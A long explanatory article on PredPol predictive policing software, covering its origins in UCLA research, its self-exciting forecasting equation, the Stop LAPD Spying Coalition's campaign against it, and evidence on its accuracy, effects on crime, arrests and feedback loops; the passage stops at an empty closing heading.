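# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, UCLA and Jeffrey Brantingham's Predictive Policing Research

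## PredPol, its makers and its opponents

PredPol was a computer program that forecast where property crime was likely to occur so that police could patrol those places beforehand. It is a well-known example of predictive policing, the use of past crime data and statistical models to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed it with several mathematicians, a criminologist and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). A company, also named PredPol, sold it to police departments around the United States. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles community group that seeks to end police surveillance programmes rather than reform them, campaigned against the software for years. In April 2019, a group of 68 UCLA academics and students asked the Police Commission, the civilian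 board that oversees the LAPD, to reject Brantingham's research.

### From research grant to company

The work began with conversations between Brantingham and two UCLA mathematicians, Andrea Bertozzi and Lincoln Chayes, about whether mathematical models could help explain criminal behaviour. According to *Predictive Policing*, an article on the mathematics, those talks led to a National Science Foundation grant. The mathematician Martin Short and George Tita, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, joined them, and by early 2010 the group was searching ten years of LAPD records for clusters of burglary, car theft and violence. George Mohler joined the project after doctoral work on polymers and fluids. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *To catch a thief*, he had a job offer in that field but found the crime project more intriguing. LAist credits him with the equation that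 turned the research into a forecasting tool.

Military grants funded part of the research. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, acknowledge grants from the research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force, as well as the National Science Foundation. The Verge's *A pioneer in predictive policing is starting a troubling new project* describes PredPol as an adaptation of Brantingham's Pentagon-funded research on forecasting battlefield casualties in Iraq. The coalition has heavily emphasized this connection. The acknowledgements confirm the military funding but don't show how much of the software came from the battlefield research. The group was studying Los Angeles burglaries early on, partly with civilian money, and took its central equation from the study of earthquakes.

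The LAPD supplied data, and Sean Malinowski, then a captain in its Foothill division, worked closely with the software and co-wrote the 2015 paper. The Daily Bruin (2013) reported that police in Santa Cruz, a city in northern California, were the first to use PredPol, in July 2011. Foothill followed that November. In Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *PredPol celebrates seventh anniversary* (2019), the company dates its incorporation to January 2012, after both departments had begun patrolling by the forecasts.

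Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Five of the paper's seven authors (Brantingham, Mohler, Short, Bertozzi and Tita) disclosed that they held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police. UCLA also invested in it, according to the critical website Architecture of Surveillance.

### How the forecasts worked

Burglaries and car thefts tend to recur in the same area, a pattern criminologists call "near-repeat" crime. A thief who has learned that a street is easy to steal from may well return to it. Earthquakes are loosely similar, since one shock temporarily raises the chance of more nearby. Seismologists describe this with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, and PredPol applied a version of it to crime reports.

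The program used only the type, place and time of each crime, with no information about suspects and no census data. In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, software on the police records server sent out new reports every hour, and the system converted each address into a point on a map. A grid divided the map into prediction boxes of 150 by 150 metres (about 500 by 500 feet), each roughly the size of a city block in Foothill. At 4 a.m. each day, the program used the previous 365 days of reports to calculate a crime rate for every box, then ranked the boxes. At roll call, officers received a printed map of the top twenty, with instructions to spend their free time there. In Foothill, those twenty boxes covered 0.38 per cent of the division's land.

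A PredPol prediction box covered about 250,000 square feet, or nearly six acres, enough to include many homes and everyone passing them. Some accounts mistakenly give the size as 500 square feet, the floor area of a small flat. The error appears in the Daily Bruin, which wrote of "500-square-foot boxes", and in an official audit, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

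The ranking came from a single equation, which Mohler and colleagues give in this form:

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

The symbols have the following meanings.

- λ_n(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t, here in crimes per day.
- μ_n is the background rate of the box, which the program estimates from the past year's crimes and treats as constant.
- t_i is the time of an earlier crime in the same box, and the sum Σ runs over all such crimes before t.
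- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off.
- ω governs how fast the extra risk fades. The average delay before a follow-on crime is 1/ω days.

In a box with the invented values μ = 0.02 a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 a day, the rate with no recent crime is 0.02 a day, or one crime every fifty days. A burglary immediately adds θω = 0.03, which then decays. After two days the addition is 0.03 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025, so the rate is about 0.045, more than double the background. After twenty days the addition is only 0.004 and the rate is about 0.024. Even at 0.045 a day, the chance of a crime in the box during a twelve-hour shift is a little over 2 per cent, so an officer sent there would usually find nothing.

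Another invented box, a busier one, has a background rate of 0.05 and has had no crime for months. That rate puts it above the box that had a burglary two days ago. Recent crimes move boxes up and down the list from day to day, but a high enough background rate can keep a box near the top without them.

Nobody can observe which burglaries are "aftershocks", so the program estimates μ, θ and ω from the records, starting with a guess. For each crime, it calculates the probability that an earlier one triggered it, which is the earlier crime's contribution to the rate divided by the whole rate. In the first invented box, a second burglary two days after the first would count as about 55 per cent aftershock and 45 per cent background. The program adds up these fractions to re-estimate θ as the number of aftershocks per crime, 1/ω as their average delay, and μ as the number of background crimes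 per day. It repeats the two steps until the values stop changing. As long as θ is below 1, each run of aftershocks eventually dies out.

The equation has no term for the police. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that officers may cut a run of crimes short and that the model does not account for this. The equation also has no term for how crimes come to be recorded, so if people in one box report more of the thefts they suffer than people in an otherwise identical box, their box gets a higher μ.

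The software in daily use differed somewhat from the trial version. By 2019, according to the Inspector General, the LAPD's forecasts drew on ten years of data and covered only theft of vehicles and theft from them. The Los Angeles trials had also included burglary of buildings.

### The coalition and its case

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 in response to a national counter-terrorism programme, not PredPol. Jamie Garcia, a member, said in Truthdig's *The Disastrous ‘War on Terror’ Has Come Home* that the programme was the Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative, which dates from 2008. Hamid Khan, the coalition's campaign coordinator, said in Just Tech's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* that the founders based themselves in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles, because they wanted to see national security "through the lens of race, poverty, and suspect bodies".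 This history helps explain why the coalition treated a program for forecasting car theft as one more part of a security state.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition set out its position in December 2016 in *Predictive Policing*, a reply to Upturn, a Washington advocacy group that had surveyed predictive policing and recommended reforms. The coalition argues that police stop and arrest Black and Latino people far more than others, that crime data therefore over-represents them, and that forecasts from this data create a feedback loop, since patrols produce crime records that send more patrols to the same place. It also objects to the commercial ties between university researchers and the firms selling their methods. Its demands include a ban on new surveillance technology, the abolition of existing police surveillance technology, reparations for people whose rights the police have violated, and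 the transfer of funding to things like housing and health care.

Better data would not satisfy this objection, because the coalition faults policing itself and regards the data as a symptom. It could object to an accurate forecast as much as to a poor one. The coalition's unfinished draft *Visualizing Predictive Policing in Los Angeles* (2017) grants that the idea of places with elevated risk is "not necessarily objectionable" but questions whether policing is a desirable response to that risk. The draft rebuilds the algorithm from the published equations, using public crime data and the statistician Kristian Lum's code. It also hypothesises that the boxes fall disproportionately in communities of colour next to commercial areas, but reports no result on this.

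The coalition made its fullest attack in May 2018, in the report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*. The report drew on residents' testimony, a survey and newly released police documents to describe a "racist feedback loop" (quoted in The Intercept, 2018). The survey suggested that a small fraction of residents experienced most of the police stops. A survey of that kind can show that policing is concentrated, but not how much of the concentration is due to an algorithm. The report also criticised what the coalition calls academic complicity, meaning university work that it believes helps or legitimises harmful policing. According to Community Resource Hub's description, the report did not recommend reforms or better oversight because the coalition considered policing "flawed by design".

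The coalition nonetheless asked the Inspector General, the Police Commission's auditor, for a review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. In July 2018 it presented its case at a special meeting of the Commission, which ordered a review three weeks later.

### Operation LASER

The 2018 report attacked two programmes that are often confused in public debate. Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, was a separate LAPD effort against gun and gang violence that did not use Brantingham's algorithm. The department designed it with a research contractor, Justice & Security Strategies, and paid for it mostly with about $900,000 in federal grants. It started in the Newton area in September 2011 and eventually spread to 16 of the LAPD's 21 areas.

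Unlike PredPol, LASER identified individuals. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. The dozen highest scorers in each area went on a list of "Chronic Offenders". Officers might send them letters, knock on their doors or check for outstanding warrants. The Inspector General found that the department had not defined a quality contact in its documents, and that two of the eight areas the auditors visited did not use the points. LASER also marked zones for extra patrol. Analysts drew these by hand from maps of gun crime and kept them for at least nine months, whereas PredPol's boxes could move with every shift.

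The coalition's argument about biased stops and arrests fits LASER more closely than PredPol. Under LASER's points system, a police stop could raise a person's score and make further stops more likely. PredPol used reports of theft and burglary, so any feedback loop would have to come from what people reported and officers recorded inside the boxes. In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition argues against LASER partly on the grounds that nearly half of the people it targeted were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. The LAPD ended LASER in April 2019, citing inconsistent data.

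### The end of PredPol

PredPol lasted another year in Los Angeles. On 21 April 2020 the police chief, Michel Moore, told the Police Commission that the department would stop using it because of the financial strain of the coronavirus pandemic. He cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and wanted the money for "other more central activities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020). He still thought the underlying principles were valid. Khan rejected Moore's explanation and told BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

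Neither account is complete. The city had frozen new contracts, and an LAPD memo of 15 April cites the freeze as the reason. But the Inspector General had reported a year earlier that the department was receiving the software free of charge, apart from indirect costs, so Moore's figure presumably refers to a future bill. The freeze also explains when the department dropped PredPol better than why it chose PredPol to cut. By then the Inspector General had been unable to say whether the software reduced crime, and two years of protest had made it hard to defend, which would have made it easy to cut. No public document shows that the protests were decisive. Moore's plan to look to other tools for locating crime suggests that the coalition had not changed his mind about the method.

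In March 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica, moving away from the word "predictive". Its announcement, which appears in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021), explained that the term had come to include facial recognition and forecasts about individuals, which the company did not support. The company also said that some customers had turned off the predictions entirely and were drawing their own patrol boxes. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that the company had made for 38 law enforcement agencies in just under three years.

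In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, moved to take over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers. EFF, a digital rights group, responded by urging cities to ban both companies' methods. SoundThinking said Geolitica would shut down at the end of that year.

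## The campaign at UCLA and the researchers' replies

In the spring of 2018, the campaign against PredPol spread to Brantingham's own department at UCLA, where anthropology students complained that his research presented racist policing as neutral mathematics. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had already raised a different objection, to academics' commercial ties to police software. Its targets included the Rutgers University inventors of Risk Terrain Modeling, a system similar to PredPol.

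### The graduate students' resolution

The Anthropology Graduate Students Association passed a resolution asking the university to look into Brantingham's research. According to Joseph Manson, a professor in the department who opposed the resolution, the students wanted to refer the work to UCLA's Vice Chancellor for Research, but this never happened. Another opponent, a UCLA academic writing for the Hoover Institution, quotes the central charge that the research "converts state racism into mathematical models" by treating police reports and "demarcated spaces" as neutral. Both men wrote hostile accounts and may have picked out the most provocative lines.

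The jargon expresses a fairly definite argument. A police report records what somebody told an officer or what an officer noticed, so it is partly a record of police activity. Sending police to a box on a map means treating the people inside it differently from the people across the street, even though the box looks like a neutral unit of area. Once the reports and boxes go into an equation, the result looks like a measurement, and the police decisions behind it are hard to see.

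The students also accused the research of "naturalizing" the criminalisation of Black people, or making a social arrangement look like a fact of nature. Brantingham had given his critics some material in 2013, when he told the Daily Bruin that "criminals are effectively foragers" and compared choosing a car to steal with choosing an animal to hunt. Foraging is his main field, and he was making a point about how people decide, but the coalition calls the comparison pseudo-science. PredPol's equation does not depend on the comparison, so the objection applies to how Brantingham explained crime and not to how the program ranked places.

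In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, dated 3 June 2018, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler call it a "reasonable concern" that predictive policing algorithms could send patrols to minority communities with discriminatory results, and they test for this with arrest data from Los Angeles. The students, however, thought the research itself was part of the problem and that more research of the same kind could hardly fix it.

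### The April letter and the Police Commission

On 2 April 2019, 68 UCLA academics and students wrote to the Police Commission. This account of their letter relies on press reports and the coalition's summaries, not the full text. The press reports name one signatory, Alveena Shah, a law student and editor in chief of the UCLA Law Review, but don't identify who drafted the letter. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021) mentioned the letter when describing its organising against academic complicity, but did not claim to have written it or gathered the signatures.

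According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, the signatories asked the commissioners to reject the PredPol research, which they said the LAPD had used to legitimise the software. They argued that the research wasn't objective because Brantingham had helped create the product he was evaluating and, they alleged, the LAPD was paying him. The first point was not in dispute, since he and his co-authors had disclosed their stock in the company. Courthouse News gives no evidence for the alleged payment, and the Inspector General had just reported that the department was getting the software for free.

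The signatories also had an ethical objection that did not depend on Brantingham's financial stake in the company. In the Daily Bruin's *Predictive policing algorithm perpetuates racial profiling by LAPD*, the columnist Lena Nguyen reported their view that the research makes policies that fall hardest on Black and Latino communities seem natural.

In a review dated 8 March, the Inspector General could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime. On 5 April the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commissioners in a memo that officers would stop using the Chronic Offender Bulletin, Operation LASER's list of individuals. The commission discussed the review on 9 April, at a meeting where protesters disrupted several speakers, according to KABC's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* (2019). UCLA graduate students read aloud from their letter.

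Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not suspend its location forecasts until it had evaluated them. Moore said dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. He promised a manual with "fair and defendable" rules and said the department would stop using terms that residents found demeaning, such as "anchor points" for crime hotspots. Bonner compared this to "working on your car as it drives down the highway". The commissioners then ordered the department to report on how it would rework its use of PredPol.

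That order did not address the students' request that the commission stop relying on Brantingham's research altogether. Bonner wanted to know whether the software could wait for an evaluation. Moore instead announced that month that the department would work with researchers and academics to improve its location forecasts, according to USC Story Space, which publishes student journalism.

### The case against the research

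The critics' argument starts with the crimes in the database, which Shah told the Daily Bruin already reflect "overpolicing of communities of color". Nguyen cited figures from Million Dollar Hoods, a research project on policing and jail, showing that African Americans are 9 per cent of the population but 46 per cent of arrests by "metropolitan police in LA". Anthony Robles, of the Youth Justice Coalition, described his own experience of the feedback loop to USC Story Space, saying that the police stopped him at least once a week when he was a teenager.

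This part of the case doesn't fit PredPol well, because the program used reports of theft and burglary, many of them from victims. The critics answer that those reports are flawed too, and Architecture of Surveillance notes that police reports and calls for service can both be unsubstantiated allegations. But false reports would bias the ranking of boxes only if they were more common in some neighbourhoods than in others.

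Leaving race out of the data doesn't satisfy the critics, and may make things worse. Residents can at least ask an officer to explain a patrol based on a hunch, but an officer with a printed forecast can give that as the reason. Nguyen argued that PredPol makes it seem normal to regard anyone in a box as a potential criminal, and Taylore Thomas, a student researcher at Million Dollar Hoods, worried about a "narrative that these communities are just more volatile". The coalition calls this "digital redlining". Redlining was the practice, common in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, of refusing to lend in neighbourhoods marked on a map as bad risks, often because Black people lived there.

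Finally, the coalition argues that academic research gives police technology "a veneer of scientific justification", and UCLA did lend its name to PredPol. According to the Hoover Institution article, the university announced in a 2015 press release that predictive policing "substantially reduces crime in Los Angeles". A police chief could use such a statement to defend a purchase.

*Against Accountability*, Schneider's (2022) UCLA master's thesis in anthropology, gives a later example of how the process can work. Brantingham was one of the researchers on a 2020 UCLA evaluation of a different LAPD programme, the Community Safety Partnership, which its supporters describe as community policing. Joe Buscaino, a city councilman and former police officer who sat on the study's advisory committee, then cited its "rigorous evaluation" when he called for more investment in the police budget. Schneider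 considers the appearance of independence perhaps the greatest benefit the university offers the police. He did part of his research with and for the coalition, so he is not a neutral observer, but his sympathies don't change the fact that Buscaino cited the study in calling for more police funding.

A careful and accurate study can lend authority to a policy just as well as a poor one can. This is probably the critics' strongest point, because it doesn't depend on showing that the records are biased.

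### Brantingham's and Bertozzi's answers

Brantingham replied in the Daily Bruin to the charge that the data is biased, saying that "some places have more crime than others" and that the police have a responsibility to deal with it. The disagreement is over whether police records show which places have more crime, since hardly anyone would deny that some do. Brantingham assumed in his reply that the records show this.

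He gave USC Story Space a fuller answer, saying that there is no accepted way to correct for bias. He said that forcing the forecasts to meet "demographic parity", an even distribution across racial and ethnic groups, would make them much less accurate because victims of crime are not evenly distributed. Police would then miss a lot of crime in some places, he said.

A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Suppose the police can patrol twenty boxes, and two neighbourhoods have equal populations, one mostly Black and the other mostly white. In the first, the chance of a theft per shift, estimated from the records, is 4 per cent in each of the ten riskiest boxes and 3 per cent in each of the next ten. In the second, it is 2 per cent in each of the ten riskiest boxes. A ranking by risk puts all twenty patrols in the first neighbourhood, where they cover 0.7 expected thefts per shift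 (10 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03). Splitting the patrols equally covers 0.6 (10 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.02), so parity reduces coverage by 0.1 expected thefts per shift.

Now suppose residents of the second neighbourhood report only half of their thefts. The true chance of a theft in its ten riskiest boxes is then 4 per cent, and the equal split covers 0.8 thefts, while the ranking still covers 0.7. Brantingham's argument therefore works if the records are about equally complete everywhere, which his critics doubt. They would need to show that the gaps in theft reports differ by neighbourhood, and neither Shah nor Nguyen offered figures on this.

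On overpolicing, Brantingham told the Daily Bruin that the algorithm "doesn't, in any way, change the number of officers" assigned to a community that day. Nguyen countered with the Inspector General's review, which describes missions directing officers to a PredPol hotspot "to provide high police visibility". These statements can both be true because the maps were meant to change where officers on a shift spent their free time, without changing how many there were. People who live in a hotspot will care how often a patrol car comes past, and the size of the shift is a poor measure of that. The forecasts could have reduced crime only by changing where officers went.

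Bertozzi defended the research in a May 2019 letter to the student newspaper, *Public perception of predictive policing is wrong, it can help reduce crime*. She wrote that the accusations against Brantingham had no merit and that much of the criticism rested on misinformation. She disclosed that she was an investor in PredPol and had one publication with Brantingham on using the software. The wider work, she wrote, had produced more than 15 peer-reviewed publications with roughly 25 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. She contrasted this openness with technology companies that keep their algorithms secret, and cited the 2015 trial as rigorous evidence that the software lowered crime. She wrote that people "signing letters denouncing Brantingham" should read the scientific literature, and that anyone who didn't understand it could come and ask.

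She had a point about openness, since the coalition could rebuild the algorithm for its 2017 draft because the researchers had published the equations. The researchers' dealings with the police were less open. In 2021 the coalition sued the LAPD for Brantingham's correspondence with police officials. The department had found more than 1,690 records but released none, saying that reviewing them would take too long. The coalition says UCLA also withheld his emails about PredPol as too difficult to share.

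She was also right that critics made mistakes, although she identified none in her letter. Nguyen, for example, understated the size of the prediction boxes, giving it as 500 square feet. But peer reviewers mostly check whether a method works as claimed, and they don't usually decide whether the police should use it. That was the main question for many of the critics, and someone could sign their letter over it without finding a mistake in the mathematics of any of the fifteen papers.

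Bertozzi was more conciliatory in 2020, when mathematicians were debating whether to work with the police. In a news article that Portside republished, she called the debates "good discussions for people to have" and said that researchers need to engage with the communities their algorithms are likely to affect.

### The October vote

By October 2019, the appeal had spread well beyond UCLA. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Demand Letter to the LA Police Commission to Annul Oct 15th Vote* (2019) reports support from over 450 academics, including faculty and students at UCLA and other universities. The coalition's role is clearer than in April, since BuzzFeed News reported that it had organised the signatories. They challenged the "ethics and merits" of Brantingham's research and connected it with "troubling legacies of anthropology and social sciences", presumably a reference to those fields'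 part in racial classification and colonial rule. The number of signatories shows that unease about the research was widespread in universities, but not how many of them had studied crime or statistics.

The LAPD presented its promised changes to the commission on 15 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will* (2019), the department would set up a unit to oversee its data programmes, consult community groups before starting new ones and publish periodic figures on the people and places it targeted. Officers would also stop logging the time they spent in prediction boxes. This would make it harder to tell whether the patrols worked, even though an assistant chief told the commissioners to expect measurable results in early 2020.

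Moore rejected the claim that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. He and the assistant chief repeatedly said that it forecast only the locations of property crimes and did not identify suspects. Hamid Khan of the coalition, who had sent the commission the academics' letter, was unimpressed by the reforms and told the crowd, "There is no kinder, gentler predictive policing system." He accused the department of "sanitizing" its programmes by dropping words like "dosage", a police term for time spent patrolling a box.

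The commissioners halted the meeting after disruption during public comment, and the crowd left once an officer declared an unlawful assembly. The coalition says police removed people violently. The commissioners then returned and approved the changes 3–0 without the public in the room. One of the five members had recused herself and another was absent, so Bonner, who had wanted a pause in April, voted in favour. He said he was encouraged by the greater oversight.

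A week later the coalition demanded that the commission annul the vote and hold a new public hearing. It complained that the commissioners had ignored the academics and let the LAPD credit PredPol with a 7.4 per cent drop in crime, based on a report the coalition described as "published by Predpol Inc." The figure came from the 2015 trial, which was published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association, not by the company. The coalition had a stronger point about the authors' stock in the company.

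### The flyers of March 2020

The software was still in use the following spring. In *Letter to LA Police Commission Re Predpol*, dated 9 March, Khan (2020) again wrote to the commission, demanding that it dismantle PredPol and hold public hearings on the LAPD's data programmes. He again cited "hundreds of Academics". By then, Jamie McBride of the Los Angeles police union had also criticised predictive policing, telling a television station in February that it "doesn't work" because even the stupidest criminal would notice the patrols and go elsewhere.

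Flyers against PredPol appeared in the hallways of the anthropology department at about the same time. Manson says UCLA's Institute on Inequality and Democracy sponsored them, and he saw them as an attempt to organise a mob against a colleague. Within days, the pandemic lockdown sent everyone home. The institute later funded Schneider's research for the coalition. UCLA's foundation had bought a stake in PredPol, so UCLA money went to both sides of the dispute.

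## Whether PredPol reduced crime and whether it was biased

The argument at UCLA was partly about whether PredPol lowered crime. Most of the evidence comes from trials that Mohler and colleagues ran in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England, between 2011 and 2013. They tested how well the program forecast crime and, separately, whether patrolling by its forecasts reduced crime. Their evidence is much better on forecasting than on crime reduction.

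### How well the program forecast crime

For each twelve-hour shift, the program and a police crime analyst each picked twenty boxes, and the researchers counted the crimes that later occurred inside them. Patrols might scare off thieves and make a good forecast look bad, so this test used only forecasts that officers had not received. For the types of crime being forecast, the table gives the share of reported crimes that occurred inside the boxes.

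| Place | Program | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The program predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three places. But the analysts in Los Angeles were not a very strong benchmark, because they mostly put boxes around the past week's crimes. The one in Southwest did no better than a plain map of the previous seven days. The program's boxes also moved much less than its makers implied by calling hotspots "dynamic". In Southwest, 97 per cent of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62 per cent were still there a month later. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from using a year of records rather than from tracking "aftershocks". Mohler and colleagues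 compared its accuracy with that of simple maps of the past three and seven days, but not of the past year.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a per cent. Plainfield suited the test because its police said they had bought the software but never used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains that a forecast counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the box during the predicted shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses. The company did not respond to the findings.

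These results are closer than they look, because Mohler and colleagues divided the hits by the number of crimes, while The Markup divided them by the number of forecasts. By the first measure, the Plainfield forecasts correctly predicted 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, about the same as in Maidstone. By the second, the program's success rate in Southwest was only about 1 per cent, as 46 crimes fell in its 4,680 boxes. Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day but had little more than one relevant crime a day, so the success rate there would have been only 1.4 per cent even if every crime had fallen in a separate box.

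The half a per cent therefore reflects the rarity of these crimes more than the quality of the algorithm. The Markup judged the forecasts only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it had no analyst's forecasts to compare them with. The low rate still matters to the people in the boxes, because nearly every visit sends an officer to a place where no such crime is about to happen. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

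### Whether patrols reduced crime

In the field trials, the program and an analyst each drew a map every day in three LAPD divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest. Officers got one of the two maps, chosen by a random number generator. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The trials covered 510 days, 249 with the program's map and 261 with the analyst's.

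The well-known 7.4 per cent reduction doesn't come from comparing those two sets of days. Mohler and colleagues took the days with the program's map and fitted a line relating crime in a division to the time officers spent in the boxes:

crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the division's expected crime with no patrols in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each minute of patrol. They estimated β at −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes. At the average patrol level of 31 minutes per box per day, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 per cent of the roughly 58 expected with no patrols. The standard error of β is 0.00043, so the data are consistent with a reduction of about 1 to 14 per cent.

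The same method gives a 3.5 per cent reduction for the analysts' maps, which could easily be chance. Early in their 2018 paper, Brantingham and colleagues say that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented, but they later concede that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that it reduced crime more than the analysts' maps did. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error.

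A more basic problem is that nobody randomly assigned patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare. On busy days there is more crime and officers have less spare time, so crime and patrol time could move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Because days were randomly assigned to the program or the analyst, crime on the two sets of days can be compared. Foothill had 346 crimes on 62 program days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the program and 8.9 with the analyst. The published totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared this way. The program could still have reduced crime more than the analyst did. If it cut crime by 7.4 per cent and the analyst by 3.5, Foothill would have had only about 14 fewer crimes on program days than on analyst days, and ordinary variation could easily hide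 that difference.

CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a catalogue that rates policing studies, calls the trial "Very Rigorous" and the strategy "Effective". The way the researchers assigned the maps supports the rating for rigour, but "Effective" seems too generous given how they arrived at the 7.4 per cent figure. Ratcliffe (2020) reports that a later randomised trial in Philadelphia found less property crime where marked cars patrolled forecast areas, though the small size of the areas again made effects hard to detect. Patrols in the right places plausibly prevent some thefts, but the evidence that PredPol's maps prevented more than an analyst's is weak.

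### Why the audit found no clear effect

By the time the Inspector General reviewed PredPol in March 2019, the LAPD was using it across the city. Officers logged 28,264 hours in PredPol's boxes in 2018, 41 per cent more than in 2017, and vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent. But the auditors had no similar area without PredPol to compare with, so they could not tell whether PredPol or something else caused the fall.

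They also couldn't trust the records of how many hours officers spent in the boxes. One system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived at a box and again when they left, while another tracked their cars automatically. In the Devonshire area, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second recorded 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. Some boxes contained police buildings, so a car parked there could count as a patrol.

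Automatic records for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to boxes, 74 per cent of which lasted less than a minute. Officers were probably just driving through on many of these visits. In the Los Angeles trials of 2011 to 2013, by contrast, the average stop lasted 20 minutes.

The audit and the trials could both be right. The January records show about two hours of patrol a day in each of the LAPD's 21 areas, compared with about ten hours in the trials. Even if the trials' estimate of β is correct, two hours a day would prevent less than one crime a week in each area. The higher, officer-entered figures for 2018 would raise that to about one and a half, or under 3 per cent of the crime in the trial divisions. This calculation is rough, since the LAPD had also stopped forecasting burglaries of buildings, but an effect of that size would be nearly impossible to find in citywide totals. The trials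 therefore don't show that the LAPD's everyday use of PredPol did any good.

### Arrests during the trials

To test for racial bias, Brantingham and colleagues looked at whom the police arrested during the same 510 days. The proportions of arrestees who were Black, Latino and white did not differ significantly between program days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

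Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on program days. The authors attribute this to the higher crime rate in the program's boxes. Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes fell from 14.9 to 8.5 in Foothill and hardly changed in the other two divisions. Total arrests did not rise in any division, so the program seems to have concentrated arrests in its boxes.

This comparison uses the analysts as its standard of fairness. Suppose an analyst, working from years of skewed police records, sends most patrols to Black neighbourhoods that have no more theft than others. A program using the same records might make the same mistake, and the racial mix of arrests would then be almost identical. The result is good evidence that PredPol didn't make arrests much more skewed than they already were, but it can't show that they were fair to begin with. Brantingham and colleagues say that their analysis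 gives no guidance on that.

Arrests also make up only 1.6 per cent of the LAPD's contacts with the public, according to the paper's figures. The authors think it unlikely that stops and searches rose while arrests stayed level, but they had no data to check this.

### Feedback loops

The coalition's main technical objection was that PredPol could create a feedback loop. Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a national health survey estimates drug use without relying on police data. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income districts than elsewhere.

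Lum and Isaac fed these records to PredPol's published algorithm and noted where it would have sent police on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that officers find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sends them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The program's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

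Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run effect of such a loop. Their model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of balls, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

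Suppose police find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other. If visits were proportional to crime, the second would get 52 per cent of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that in their urn model it eventually gets practically all of them. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the starting number of balls of each colour, so old records can permanently affect patrols.

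Reports from residents make a big difference because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. Suppose resident reports and police discoveries count equally, and let x be the second neighbourhood's share of visits. Its new records build up in proportion to 0.11 × (½ + ½x), and the first neighbourhood's in proportion to 0.10 × (½ + ½(1 − x)). The split settles when x equals the second neighbourhood's share of new records, which happens at about 0.536. That neighbourhood then gets 54 per cent of the visits instead of 52, which is a distortion but hardly a runaway one.

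Larger differences in crime can produce larger errors. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland drug data, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when resident reports were included. They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, and more of them in places that officers visit often. This requires knowing which crimes officers discovered, which Plainfield's crime reports, for example, did not record.

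### Does it help that victims report the crimes?

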